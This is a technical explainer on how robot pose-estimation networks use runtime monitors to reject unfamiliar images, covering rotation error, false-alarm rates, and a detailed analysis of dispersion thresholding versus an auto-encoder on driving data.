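# Rejecting unfamiliar inputs in learned pose estimation for safety-critical robots

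## How robots estimate pose with neural networks, and what it means to reject an input

Pose estimation uses sensor data, usually camera images, to work out where something is and which way it faces. The pose may be that of the camera itself, and so of the car, drone or aircraft carrying it, or that of an object a robot arm is about to grasp. A full pose has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation. Robots act on these estimates directly. For example, an arm closes its gripper where the estimated pose places a mug's handle, and a landing system steers by the estimated position of the runway.

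Neural networks now do much of the pose estimation in robots. They return a pose for any image, including images unlike anything in their training data, and a bad pose has the same format as a good one. Engineers therefore add a monitor, a component that computes a score for each input or estimate and withholds the estimate when the score crosses a threshold. This is called rejection, or abstention.

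### Rotations and the error between them

An error in position is a distance in metres. An error in orientation is harder to define, because rotations do not add and subtract like ordinary numbers. *Learning and Optimization with 3D Orientations* (Ntagkas, Tsakonas and colleagues, 2025) states that a 3×3 matrix R describes a rotation if RRᵀ = I and det R = 1, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R and I is the identity matrix. The first condition ensures that R preserves lengths and angles, and the second rules out mirror images. The set of all such matrices is called SO(3). The sum of two of them is generally not a rotation, and subtracting one from another does not give the rotation between them.

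Multiplication does the job instead. The product R₁R₂ᵀ is the rotation that leads from the second orientation to the first, and it equals I when the two agree. Its angle is the angular error:

θ = arccos((tr(R₁R₂ᵀ) − 1)/2)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The result lies between 0° and 180°. Suppose a drone has turned 30° about the vertical axis and its network estimates 42°. The relative rotation is a 12° turn about the same axis, with diagonal entries 0.978, 0.978 and 1. The trace is 2.956; subtracting 1 and halving leaves 0.978, whose arccosine is 12°. With a shared axis one could have subtracted the angles in one's head. The formula earns its keep when the axes differ.

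Instead of a matrix, many networks output a unit quaternion, which consists of four numbers (w, x, y, z) whose squares sum to one. For a turn by an angle α about some axis, w is cos(α/2), and the other three numbers are the unit vector along the axis multiplied by sin(α/2). The drone's 30° turn becomes (0.966, 0, 0, 0.259). Reversing all four signs gives the same rotation, so q and −q are equivalent. *Learning with 3D rotations, a hitchhiker's guide to SO(3)* (Geist, Frey and colleagues, 2024) explains that this makes quaternions awkward training targets, because nearby rotations can have distant quaternions. Some designers therefore use larger outputs, such as a symmetric 4×4 matrix A.

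### Direct regression, and keypoints with a solver

In direct regression, the network maps the image straight to the pose. *PoseNet* (Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla, 2015) established this approach by replacing the class outputs of an image classifier with seven numbers, three for position and four for a quaternion giving orientation. Training minimised the position error plus β times the quaternion error, with β chosen so that neither term dominated. It ranged from 120 to 750 for indoor scenes and from 250 to 2,000 outdoors. The network took 5 milliseconds per image and estimated the camera's pose with errors of about 2 metres and 6° outdoors.

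Later regressors are much more accurate than PoseNet. On 7-Scenes, a benchmark of seven indoor scenes, PoseNet's median errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 metres and from about 8° to 14°, depending on the scene. *GeLoc3r* (2025) lists four later regressors whose errors, averaged over the same scenes, are between 2 and 8 centimetres and between 0.8° and 3°. *MultiLoc* (2026) distinguishes absolute pose regression, which estimates the pose in the fixed frame of one scene, from relative pose regression, which estimates it relative to a second image.

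In the other main design, the network finds keypoints and a separate solver computes the pose. For an object of known shape, the designer chooses the keypoints on its 3D model, such as the corners of a box. The network locates them in the image, often by producing a heatmap for each one, with the peak marking its likely location. A Perspective-n-Point (PnP) solver then calculates the rotation and translation that would project the 3D points onto the locations the network found. Chan (2026), in *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, notes that recent work on object pose favours this design for its accuracy, and that direct regressors tend to struggle when part of the object is hidden by other things. However, networks usually predict each keypoint independently, so a few misplaced points can make the whole pose wrong. Some methods are hybrids, such as *GRLoc* (2025),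 in which the network regresses geometric quantities and a solver computes the camera pose from them.

### Why a regressor always answers

Kendall and colleagues chose quaternions because any four numbers that aren't all zero become a valid rotation when divided by their length. Suppose the network receives an image of static and its last layer outputs the meaningless values (0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0.04). Dividing by their length, 0.055, gives (0.548, −0.183, 0.365, 0.730), a unit quaternion that encodes a rotation of about 114°. If downstream software checks that the quaternion has length one, it will pass. Normalisation also discards the original length, the only thing that might have looked odd, so a raw output ten times as large would have given the same rotation. Position offers even less to check, since any three numbers are valid coordinates.

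Keypoint systems have a milder form of the problem. A heatmap has a highest value even when the object is absent, and the solver will often find a pose for the resulting points. But that pose may fit the points badly, and a monitor can measure how badly.

Older localisation software matches small distinctive patches between images, and its failures tend to be obvious. Kendall and colleagues tested PoseNet on photographs taken at dusk, in fog and with heavy motion blur, none of which appeared in training. Patch matching failed on these images, so the researchers had no true pose to compare with and judged the network's estimates by overlaying the predicted view on the photograph. Many looked right, but as the blur grew, the estimated camera position moved closer to the building, because blurring enlarges a building's outline, and nothing in the output indicated this drift.

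### Unfamiliar, wrong, unsafe

A monitor may try to detect an unfamiliar input, a wrong output or an unsafe consequence. These overlap, but less than one might hope.

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input comes from conditions that the training data did not represent. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give everyday causes such as a camera that has begun to blur, more fog than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads but driven in Britain. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that OOD has no precise, generally accepted definition. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell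 from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Without an agreed definition, the experimenter has to decide at which step the photographs become OOD.

A wrong output is easier to define. Chan calls a pose correct if its angular error is at most a tolerance τ, and incorrect otherwise. The choice of τ matters, since an error of 8° is incorrect at τ = 5° but correct at τ = 10°, but the robot's task can determine it. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by this standard, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts it. Under this standard, a good monitor rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of where the input came from.

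Whether a wrong output is unsafe depends on what the robot does with it. The same 8° error matters little when a drone is hovering in open air but a great deal when it is flying a metre from a power line.

Suppose a drone learned to navigate a corridor with white walls, and someone repaints a wall green. The new images are OOD by any measure of colour. If the network estimates orientation from door frames and the edge of the floor, its estimates stay accurate, so a monitor that rejects these images grounds a drone that would have flown as before. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector designed to ignore changes in colour or lighting when they don't affect the robot's behaviour, but to respond to changes such as denser obstacles. It measures how badly whole runs go, for example by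 how near the drone came to an obstacle, and raises an alarm when this measure exceeds a bound derived from training. Because it needs completed runs, usually a handful, it cannot reject an individual image.

The opposite case, a wrong estimate on a familiar image, is worse. If the two ends of the corridor look alike, the network may report a heading that is off by 180 degrees on an ordinary image. A familiarity check accepts the image, and the result is a silent failure, meaning a wrong estimate that no check stops.

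Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a network's errors on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector for image classifiers by using the known labels of their test sets to reject every unfamiliar image and accept all others. They tested it with two network architectures on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which included new kinds of object, altered images and deliberate attacks. For new kinds of object, which the classifier cannot label correctly, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. The rest were mistakes on familiar images. For altered images and attacks, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers. The percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images the tests included, and classification is not pose estimation, but the detector would miss some errors in any network that sometimes errs on familiar inputs.

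Guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an image can look valid and yield a numerically confident output even though the features used for the prediction are missing inside the network.

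### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data of the right sort would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. For example, a plain cylindrical can looks the same however far it has turned about its long axis, so no number of training images will reveal the angle.

Unfamiliarity concerns epistemic uncertainty, but an image can involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if the training set lacked motion blur, adding blurred images would make blur familiar to the model but would not recover the detail that the blur removed. Epistemic uncertainty can also arise when test conditions match training conditions. Sinha and colleagues observe that a model may still do badly on rare inputs because its finite training set contained too few of them.

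The distinction matters for choosing a monitor because a network that has learned to report wide uncertainty for symmetrical cans may still be confidently wrong about an object that wasn't in its training data.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

The system gives each input x a score s(x), with higher values more suspicious, and rejects x when s(x) > t, where t is the threshold. The kept fraction is the share of inputs for which the system returns an estimate. A missed detection is a bad case that the system accepts, and a false alarm is the rejection of an input whose estimate was good enough to use. Lowering t catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms and shrinks the kept fraction.

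*A Smooth Representation of Belief over SO(3) for Deep Rotation Learning* (Peretroukhin, Giamou and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold t at a quantile of the scores on the training images, which requires no examples of failure. A threshold at the 75th percentile therefore rejects a quarter of the training images. Hodge and colleagues instead recommend starting from the requirement, stated as a permitted false positive rate at a given true positive rate. Other systems return a set of possible answers rather than a score. Conformal prediction, for example, calibrates this set to contain the true answer at a chosen rate.

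To compare scores without choosing a threshold t, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as t varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not account for how common bad cases are, which can determine whether a score is useful in operation.

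Suppose a camera captures 10,000 images, of which 1% are out-of-distribution (OOD). Assume for simplicity that the network gets the pose wrong on all of these and on no others. The monitor catches 95% of the OOD images and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest.

| | Rejected | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All images | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

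Of the 590 alarms, 495 are false, so only about one in six is genuine. Yet any score that achieves these two rates has an AUROC above 0.9. The monitor does its main job well, reducing the share of bad estimates among those kept from 1% to about 0.05%, but it raises false alarms often. At 30 images a second, the sequence lasts five and a half minutes and contains, on average, three false alarms every two seconds. A drone that can coast on its inertial sensors for a few frames may tolerate that, but one that lands at every alarm cannot. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to just under 1%. Partly for this reason, Chan also reports the AUPRC, which tracks the share of alarms that are genuine and therefore depends on how rare bad estimates are.

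Measured results can be much worse than those in this invented example. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft was inside the approved approach cone. The second checked whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges were within their range in training. The third compared the network's internal features with those of its correct detections. On 2,212 synthetic test images, the network was wrong about 20% of the time by a strict standard. Together, the monitors rejected about half of those errors, but they also rejected correct outputs for 31% of all images.

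The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Nearly all of the improvement over random rejection came from the check on internal features, which caught 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The image-property check also caught 20% of the errors, but it rejected 19% of the images. On this test, unfamiliar brightness or texture was almost no help in predicting whether the network was wrong.

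The ranking reversed on corrupted images. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The image-property check rejected all of these failures, while the check on internal features caught only about one in seventeen. But the image-property check also rejected nearly every image under the mildest noise, where the network was still right on two out of three. Dario and colleagues judge that such monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

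## Dispersion thresholding: a familiarity score read from the predicted rotation

Dispersion thresholding lets a monitor reject unfamiliar images using numbers the rotation network already outputs, so the robot needs no second network or repeated predictions. Peretroukhin and colleagues, who named the rule, built a network with ten outputs, more than a rotation needs, and found that these outputs also indicate how familiar the image is. The rule covers only orientation, so a system that also estimates position needs another check for that.

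### From ten numbers to a rotation

The ten outputs, θ₁ to θ₁₀, fill a symmetric 4×4 matrix A. With semicolons between the rows, it reads

A = [θ₁ θ₂ θ₃ θ₄; θ₂ θ₅ θ₆ θ₇; θ₃ θ₆ θ₈ θ₉; θ₄ θ₇ θ₉ θ₁₀]

The predicted rotation is the unit quaternion q that minimizes qᵀAq. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only stretches, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor, so a unit eigenvector gives qᵀAq = λ. The minimum is the smallest of the four eigenvalues λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ λ₃ ≤ λ₄, and q is the corresponding unit eigenvector, which can be found without a search. For example, if A is diagonal with entries 0, 3, 4 and 5, then q is (1, 0, 0, 0), which means no rotation. The quaternion −q gives the same minimum and the same rotation.

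The predicted rotation is ambiguous only when λ₁ = λ₂. Peretroukhin and colleagues do nothing to prevent exact ties, since they almost never occur. Near-ties matter, however, because a tiny change in A can then alter the predicted rotation greatly.

The matrix A comes from Wahba's problem, an older calculation that finds the rotation that best aligns one set of directions with another. Each matched pair of directions contributes a matrix divided by the variance of the measurement noise, and A is the sum. Halving the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the contribution, so the size of A reflects how much good evidence there is. A camera image comes with no matched directions, so the network has to produce A without them. The main difficulty with the method is that the size of A may then no longer reflect the amount of good evidence.

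### Why not predict the quaternion directly?

Suppose a mug stands on a turntable and a camera photographs it through a full turn. Its quaternion starts at (1, 0, 0, 0), passes through (0, 0, 0, 1) at 180° and reaches (−1, 0, 0, 0) at 360°. The mug is back in its original orientation and the last photograph matches the first, but the quaternion has changed sign. A network gives only one output for each photograph, so the correct output has to jump somewhere in the turn.

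The usual convention of keeping the first number positive puts the jump at 180°. At 179° the target is (0.009, 0, 0, 1), and at 181° it is (0.009, 0, 0, −1). Geist and colleagues explain that the slope of the target function grows without limit near such a point. A network is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp. Halfway along the ramp it outputs (0.009, 0, 0, 0), which normalises to (1, 0, 0, 0), an error of 180°. Scoring the output against the closer of q and −q does not remove the problem, because a full turn still ends on the opposite sign.

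In *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general test. A representation needs a function f from the network's outputs to rotations and a function g back, with f(g(R)) = R for every rotation R. They call the representation continuous if g is continuous. For topological reasons, no continuous g exists when the network has four outputs or fewer, but five or six are enough. When they trained networks to encode rotations and recover them, discontinuous representations had mean errors up to 14 times those of continuous ones, and some of their errors stayed above 170° after training converged.

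For the matrix A, a suitable g maps the quaternion q to I − qqᵀ. Both q and −q give the same matrix, so the choice of sign doesn't affect the result. Multiplying this matrix by q gives zero, and multiplying it by any vector perpendicular to q returns that vector. Its eigenvalues are therefore 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the eigenvector for 0 is q, as required. The map is smooth, and therefore continuous, everywhere. Between 179° and 181° on the turntable, the entries that change most go from −0.009 to 0.009.

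Predicting A instead of a quaternion can reduce error. Peretroukhin and colleagues trained networks to find the rotation between two sets of 100 noisy directions, in 25 runs with different learning rates. When rotations could reach 180°, A gave the lowest errors and quaternions the highest. On 3D point clouds of aeroplanes, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Projective Manifold Gradient Layer for Deep Rotation Regression*, measured mean errors of 9.7° for quaternions, 5.3° for A, and 4.7° for a 3×3 matrix projected onto the nearest rotation. For small rotations, such as the degree or so between consecutive frames of a driving video, the choice barely affects accuracy, and the reason to prefer A is the familiarity score.

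### The distribution that A defines

The Bingham distribution gives each unit quaternion a probability density, and gives q and −q the same one. In terms of A the density is

p(q) = exp(−qᵀAq) / N

where N is the constant that makes the total probability one. The density peaks where qᵀAq is smallest, at the predicted rotation. Adding the same constant to all four eigenvalues changes nothing, because N absorbs it. Only the gaps λ₂ − λ₁, λ₃ − λ₁ and λ₄ − λ₁ matter.

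Each gap controls how quickly the density falls as the rotation turns away from the predicted one about one of three perpendicular axes. A turn of α about an axis with gap g reduces the density to exp(−g sin²(α/2)) of its peak. With a gap of 100, the density is 47% of its peak at 10° and 5% at 20°. With a gap of 1, it is still 37% at 180°, so almost any turn about that axis remains plausible.

### The score and its threshold

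Peretroukhin and colleagues collect the gaps in the matrix Λ = −A + λ₁I, whose eigenvalues are zero and the three gaps with a minus sign. Their score is its trace. The trace of −A is −(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄) and that of λ₁I is 4λ₁, so

tr(Λ) = 3λ₁ − λ₂ − λ₃ − λ₄

Since λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue, the score is never positive. The diagonal example with entries 0, 3, 4 and 5 scores −12. When the score is near zero, the eigenvalues are close together and the distribution is almost flat, so dispersion thresholding treats the image as unfamiliar.

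If the threshold is a quantile of the training scores, say a 75th percentile of −4, the system keeps a new image that scores −9 and rejects one that scores −3. In discussing their driving data, Peretroukhin and colleagues say the metric grows in magnitude on unfamiliar images, which is backwards if taken literally. Their rule keeps the lowest scores, so the scores of unfamiliar images must rise towards zero.

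### The averaging conjecture

It is not obvious why dispersion thresholding should work. The network trains on the chordal loss, the sum of squared differences between the entries of the predicted and true rotation matrices. For an angular error θ, this loss equals 4 − 4cos θ, which ranges from 0 to 8. It depends on the network's output only through the predicted rotation, so it does not reward a correct spread. A Bingham likelihood would, but Peretroukhin and colleagues avoided it because its normalizing constant N is hard to compute.

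Their explanation starts from how one averages rotations. Under the chordal distance, the average of the unit quaternions q₁, …, qₙ is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of −(q₁q₁ᵀ + … + qₙqₙᵀ). The last layer of the network has a similar form:

A = γ₁A(w₁) + … + γₙA(wₙ) + A(b)

Here γ₁ to γₙ are the features that the rest of the network computes from the image. The columns w₁ to wₙ of the last weight matrix and the bias b each contain ten numbers, so each defines a matrix. One can regard these matrices as learned base rotations and the features as weights in an average. The base rotations must be spread widely enough to cover the training data. On this account, a familiar image gives most weight to similar base rotations, while an unfamiliar one spreads its weight over dissimilar ones, which partly cancel because the set of rotations is closed and bounded.

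The arithmetic bears this out in simple cases. In each row below the weights add up to two.

| Base rotations | Eigenvalues of A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical | −2, 0, 0, 0 | −6 |
| Two that are 90° apart | −1.71, −0.29, 0, 0 | −4.83 |
| Two that are 180° apart | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −2 |
| Four, each 180° from the others | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 |

For two bases separated by an angle θ, the score is −2 − 4cos(θ/2), so it rises steadily as they move apart.

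The pair 180° apart also exposes a weakness in the score. If one base is no rotation and the other is a half-turn about the vertical axis, then λ₁ = λ₂ and every heading fits equally well. The score is still −2, because the other two gaps are nonzero. Scaling this matrix by 50 gives a score of −100, which would mark the image as very familiar even though the heading is undetermined.

A larger problem with the analogy is that the network's base matrices can be any symmetric matrices and its features can have any size, whereas in a true average each base contributes exactly −qqᵀ and the weights are positive with a fixed sum. If the two opposed bases have a weight of three each, the eigenvalues are −3, −3, 0 and 0 and the score is −6, the same as for two bases in full agreement with a weight of one each. Cancellation therefore makes unfamiliar images stand out only if those images do not also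 produce larger features. Peretroukhin and colleagues call their account a conjecture and leave a thorough investigation to future work.

### What the training loss leaves free

Multiplying A by a positive constant c doesn't change its eigenvectors, so the predicted rotation and the chordal loss stay the same, but the score is multiplied by c. This is harmless if c is the same for every image, because the threshold scales with the scores.

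But c can differ from image to image. Dividing each image's A by the square of its score in a trained network changes a score of −10 to −0.1 and a score of −2 to −0.5, which reverses the two images' familiarity ranking. The predicted rotations and the training loss stay the same. The loss is therefore the same whether the score ranks familiarity correctly or backwards. If the score works, it must be because of the network's structure, its starting weights or the way it trains.

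The smooth map from the continuity argument shows the same freedom. It sends each rotation q to the matrix I − qqᵀ, which has a score of −3 for every q. A network that output this matrix for the correct q on every image would predict every rotation perfectly, but its score would be the same for all images and so could not be used to reject unfamiliar ones.

Sato, Ikeda and Nishiwaki (2023), in *A Probabilistic Rotation Representation for Symmetric Shapes*, tested how the chordal loss affects the eigenvalues when the correct spread is known. They drew 100 rotations from a known Bingham distribution and fitted A to them directly, without a network. For a distribution with a single narrow peak, the fitted peak was only 0.11° off, but the fitted spread was too broad. For a distribution spread evenly around an axis, like the possible orientations of a wine bottle, the fit was a single peak at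 one arbitrary rotation. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which is zero for a perfect match, was 29.8, compared with 0.13 for a fit with the Bingham likelihood. The chordal fit also got worse as they increased the starting value of A. This may be because the gradient shrinks in proportion as A grows, so a large matrix barely changes from its starting value.

These experiments tested ambiguous objects, not unfamiliar images, so they do not establish whether the score can detect unfamiliarity. They show, however, that converting the eigenvalues into degrees of uncertainty is unsafe.

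The size of the output also depends on how the network computes its gradients. Chen and colleagues changed only this step. Their gradient moves the raw output towards the closest point that would give the desired rotation. That point is always nearer to zero than the current output, so the outputs shrank almost to zero during training, whether the network used four, six, nine or ten numbers. A small extra term, with a weight of 0.01, kept their average length roughly constant. With this term, the share of aeroplanes that A placed within 5° rose from 61% to 93%. Anyone who adopts the new gradient for its accuracy would have to retest the familiarity score, because the gradient directly affects the quantity the score measures.

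### Why outputs shrink on unfamiliar images

Research on other networks is relevant here because the score is close to being a length. Subtracting the mean eigenvalue from each diagonal entry of A changes neither the rotation nor the score. The magnitude of the score always lies between about 1.15 and 3.46 times the length of the resulting matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Peretroukhin and colleagues also found that the length of the raw output, which is discarded when a quaternion is normalised, works well as an uncertainty measure for other rotation representations.

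The closest parallel is in networks trained on cosine similarity, which depends on an output vector's direction but not its length. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) reports that image classifiers trained this way produced shorter output vectors for misclassified and out-of-distribution images. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, offer a reason. If a loss ignores length, its gradient is perpendicular to the output vector, and a perpendicular step can only lengthen the vector. For example, a step of length 1 changes a vector's length from 10 to √101, or about 10.05. Training takes many such steps for kinds of input that appear often and none for unfamiliar ones.

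They trained two such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Output vectors were slightly shorter for new photographs of the same classes and much shorter for CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The same happened when they swapped the two datasets. Classification was also more accurate when the vectors were longer.

The chordal loss ignores the length of A, so its gradient is perpendicular to A and the same reasoning applies. This reasoning isn't a proof, because all images share the same weights, and a training step that lengthens the output for one image may shorten it for another. The outputs of one of the two networks shrank even without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Draganov and colleagues leave open whether any bound connects an output's length with its distance from the training data.

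If this mechanism underlies dispersion thresholding, the score partly measures how often similar images appeared in training. In a simulation by Draganov and colleagues, more frequent classes ended up with longer vectors. A car's network trained mostly on straight roads might therefore reject images of sharp bends even when its pose estimates for them are accurate.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a different mechanism. In tests on eight datasets of images and text, network outputs tended towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best single answer possible without using the input. To find out why, Kang and colleagues applied increasing rotation to handwritten digits and increasing noise to photographs, and followed the signal through the layers. A layer's weights respond only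 to some directions in its input. Features from training images lay mostly along these directions, but features from altered images did so less as the alteration increased. The signal therefore faded from layer to layer until the biases, which do not depend on the image, dominated the output.

In the last layer of a rotation network, this effect would look just like the averaging that Peretroukhin and colleagues describe, since both make the weighted sum of base matrices small. But it doesn't depend on the geometry of rotations, and it would shrink almost any set of outputs. Suppose the last layer turns 1,000 features into ten outputs. The outputs respond to at most ten directions out of 1,000, and on average only 1% of the squared length of a randomly oriented feature vector would lie along those directions.

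One could separate the explanations by recording the features γ for familiar and unfamiliar images. If γ shrinks on unfamiliar images, the signal faded in earlier layers. If γ keeps its length and only the weighted sum shrinks, the cancellation happens in the last layer, though one would still need to check whether the base matrices resemble rotations. Later work supports the observation that outputs often shrink on unfamiliar inputs, but explains the shrinkage without assuming that the network averages rotations.

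A fading signal also does not guarantee a score near zero. It leaves the bias matrix A(b), whose size the chordal loss does not fix either. If the eigenvalues of A(b) are far apart, the scores of unfamiliar images will settle on the accepted side of the threshold.

This shrinkage has exceptions. Kang and colleagues did not find their pattern for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unrecognisable images can also activate a network's filters. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), natural photographs from outside the training classes tended to have longer feature vectors than photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection, though this varied between models. *COSTARR* (2025) summarises the "familiarity hypothesis", according to which scores based on a classifier's outputs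 reject an unknown object only when familiar features are missing, and fail when unexpected ones are present. A pose network might fail in the same way in a corridor with a large mirror, because the reflected door frames would look familiar too.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers can produce ever larger values, rather than smaller ones, as inputs move away from the training data. The ten entries of A are unbounded outputs. If they grow in proportion, the predicted rotation does not change but the score becomes more negative, so dispersion thresholding treats the images furthest from the training data as the most familiar.

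## Dispersion thresholding on a car and a drone

Peretroukhin and colleagues tested dispersion thresholding on camera images from a car and a small drone. In both experiments, a convolutional network received two consecutive images and predicted how the camera had rotated between them. Visual odometry, which tracks a vehicle by chaining together the small movements between images, needs this rotation. The researchers suggest using the learned rotations to correct a conventional odometry program. Rejecting a prediction then does little harm, because the program can run without the correction.

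### Driving images with black rectangles

The car images come from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Peretroukhin and colleagues used its residential and city recordings and held out sequences 00, 02 and 05 for testing. For each test sequence, they trained a separate network on the remaining sequences. Each network was therefore tested on a drive that was not in its training data, though the streets were similar. The camera typically turned about one degree between images.

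The researchers created unfamiliar images by blacking out random rectangles in the test images, and they left the training images unchanged. They label this test "50%", presumably because they corrupted half of the images. Dispersion thresholding kept roughly half as many images here as in the clean test, which supports that reading.

On sequence 00, the network's mean error was 0.17° on clean images and 0.71° with the corruption. The monitor rejected every image whose score was above the 75th percentile of the training scores. It kept 69.5% of the clean images and 37.3% of the images in the corrupted test. The mean error of the remaining estimates was 0.12° in both tests.

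The averages understate the error on the corrupted images. If the clean half of the test had its usual error of 0.17°, the corrupted half must have averaged about 1.25° to bring the overall mean to 0.71°. That is as large as the rotation the network was meant to measure, so its estimates on those images were useless.

The improvement on clean images is more surprising. The 30.5% of clean images that the monitor rejected must have had a mean error of about 0.28°, more than twice that of the images it kept. The score evidently picks out harder images even among clean ones, but it is unclear why they are harder. Many may show bends, where the camera turns further between images and there is more rotation to get wrong. Bends are also probably rarer in the training data than straight road. A monitor that rejected bends would lower the mean error, but it would leave the car without an estimate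 where rotation matters most. Peretroukhin and colleagues do not report separate errors for bends and straights.

A corruption rate of one half is also extreme. Suppose that only 100 images in 10,000 have black rectangles, and that the monitor catches 99 of them. It would also reject 30.5% of the 9,900 clean images, or about 3,020, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. Most of these false alarms result from the choice of threshold. A looser threshold might catch nearly as many corrupted images, but the published table covers only the 75th percentile.

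### The auto-encoder as a rival

For comparison, the researchers trained an auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it in a narrow middle layer. One built for mobile robots in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022), for instance, compresses each camera frame to 128 numbers. That is too few to describe every possible image, so the network has to rely on what its training images have in common. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) gives the usual reasoning that the compression should work badly on other kinds of image, so the difference between an image and its reconstruction can measure novelty. An auto-encoder trained on streets might reconstruct a photograph of a corridor as a blur, and the monitor would then reject the photograph.

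Robots had already used auto-encoders to detect novel inputs. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, let a neural network steer a robot while an auto-encoder checked the images. In familiar kinds of surroundings, the robot travelled 50% faster than under a cautious baseline. When an image looked novel, the robot went back to the cautious behaviour and collected new training data. Roy also co-wrote the dispersion thresholding paper. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, built a single model that detected situations with too little training data and could also output steering commands. They used data from a full-size autonomous car. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) still counts auto-encoders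 among the most common novelty detectors.

Peretroukhin and colleagues scored each image by the mean absolute difference between its pixels and those of its reconstruction. They paired this monitor with a network that used the six-number rotation output of Zhou and colleagues, whereas dispersion thresholding needs the matrix A. This difference hardly affects the comparison, because the two networks had similar errors without rejection. Each pair of errors in the table gives the mean before and after rejection.

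| Sequence | Monitor | Error on clean test | Kept | Error on corrupted test | Kept | "Precision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Dispersion | 0.17° → 0.12° | 69.5% | 0.71° → 0.12° | 37.3% | 99.0% |
| 00 | Auto-encoder | 0.17° → 0.16° | 32.0% | 0.68° → 0.61° | 19.1% | 57.4% |
| 02 | Dispersion | 0.16° → 0.12° | 70.1% | 0.72° → 0.11° | 34.0% | 99.5% |
| 02 | Auto-encoder | 0.15° → 0.19° | 15.4% | 0.69° → 0.47° | 9.9% | 77.8% |
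| 05 | Dispersion | 0.12° → 0.09° | 79.1% | 0.72° → 0.10° | 39.2% | 97.4% |
| 05 | Auto-encoder | 0.11° → 0.10° | 41.6% | 0.76° → 0.40° | 27.7% | 76.1% |

The two monitors had very different thresholds. For the auto-encoder, the researchers used the largest reconstruction error on any training image, which is the most lenient quantile of the training errors. This rule has a long history, according to *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021). If the auto-encoder's errors had been similar on the test and training drives, it would have kept nearly all of the clean test images, but it kept between 15% and 42%. With a threshold at the 75th percentile, it would have kept even fewer.

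Dispersion thresholding kept 69.5%, 70.1% and 79.1% of the images on the three clean drives, much closer to the intended 75% than the auto-encoder came. An engineer could therefore have set this threshold from the training data and roughly predicted how often the system would return an estimate on a new street, but could not have done so with the auto-encoder's threshold. The auto-encoder's pixel error depends heavily on what is in view. A street lined with trees is probably harder to reproduce than one lined with plain walls, even though a rotation network may cope equally well with both.

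On sequence 02, the auto-encoder discarded 85% of the clean images, which raised the mean error from 0.15° to 0.19°. Evidently, the images that were easy to reproduce were not the ones whose rotations were easy to estimate.

### Reading the "precision" column

A footnote in the paper defines precision as the percentage of corrupted images that the monitor rejected. That cannot be right if half of the images were corrupted. Sequence 00 has 4,540 image pairs, so 2,270 would be corrupted. If the auto-encoder had rejected 57.4% of these, it would have kept the other 967. But it kept only 867 pairs in total, or 19.1%, including clean ones. Sequence 02 has the same contradiction, since the auto-encoder would have kept 517 corrupted pairs but kept only 461 pairs in total.

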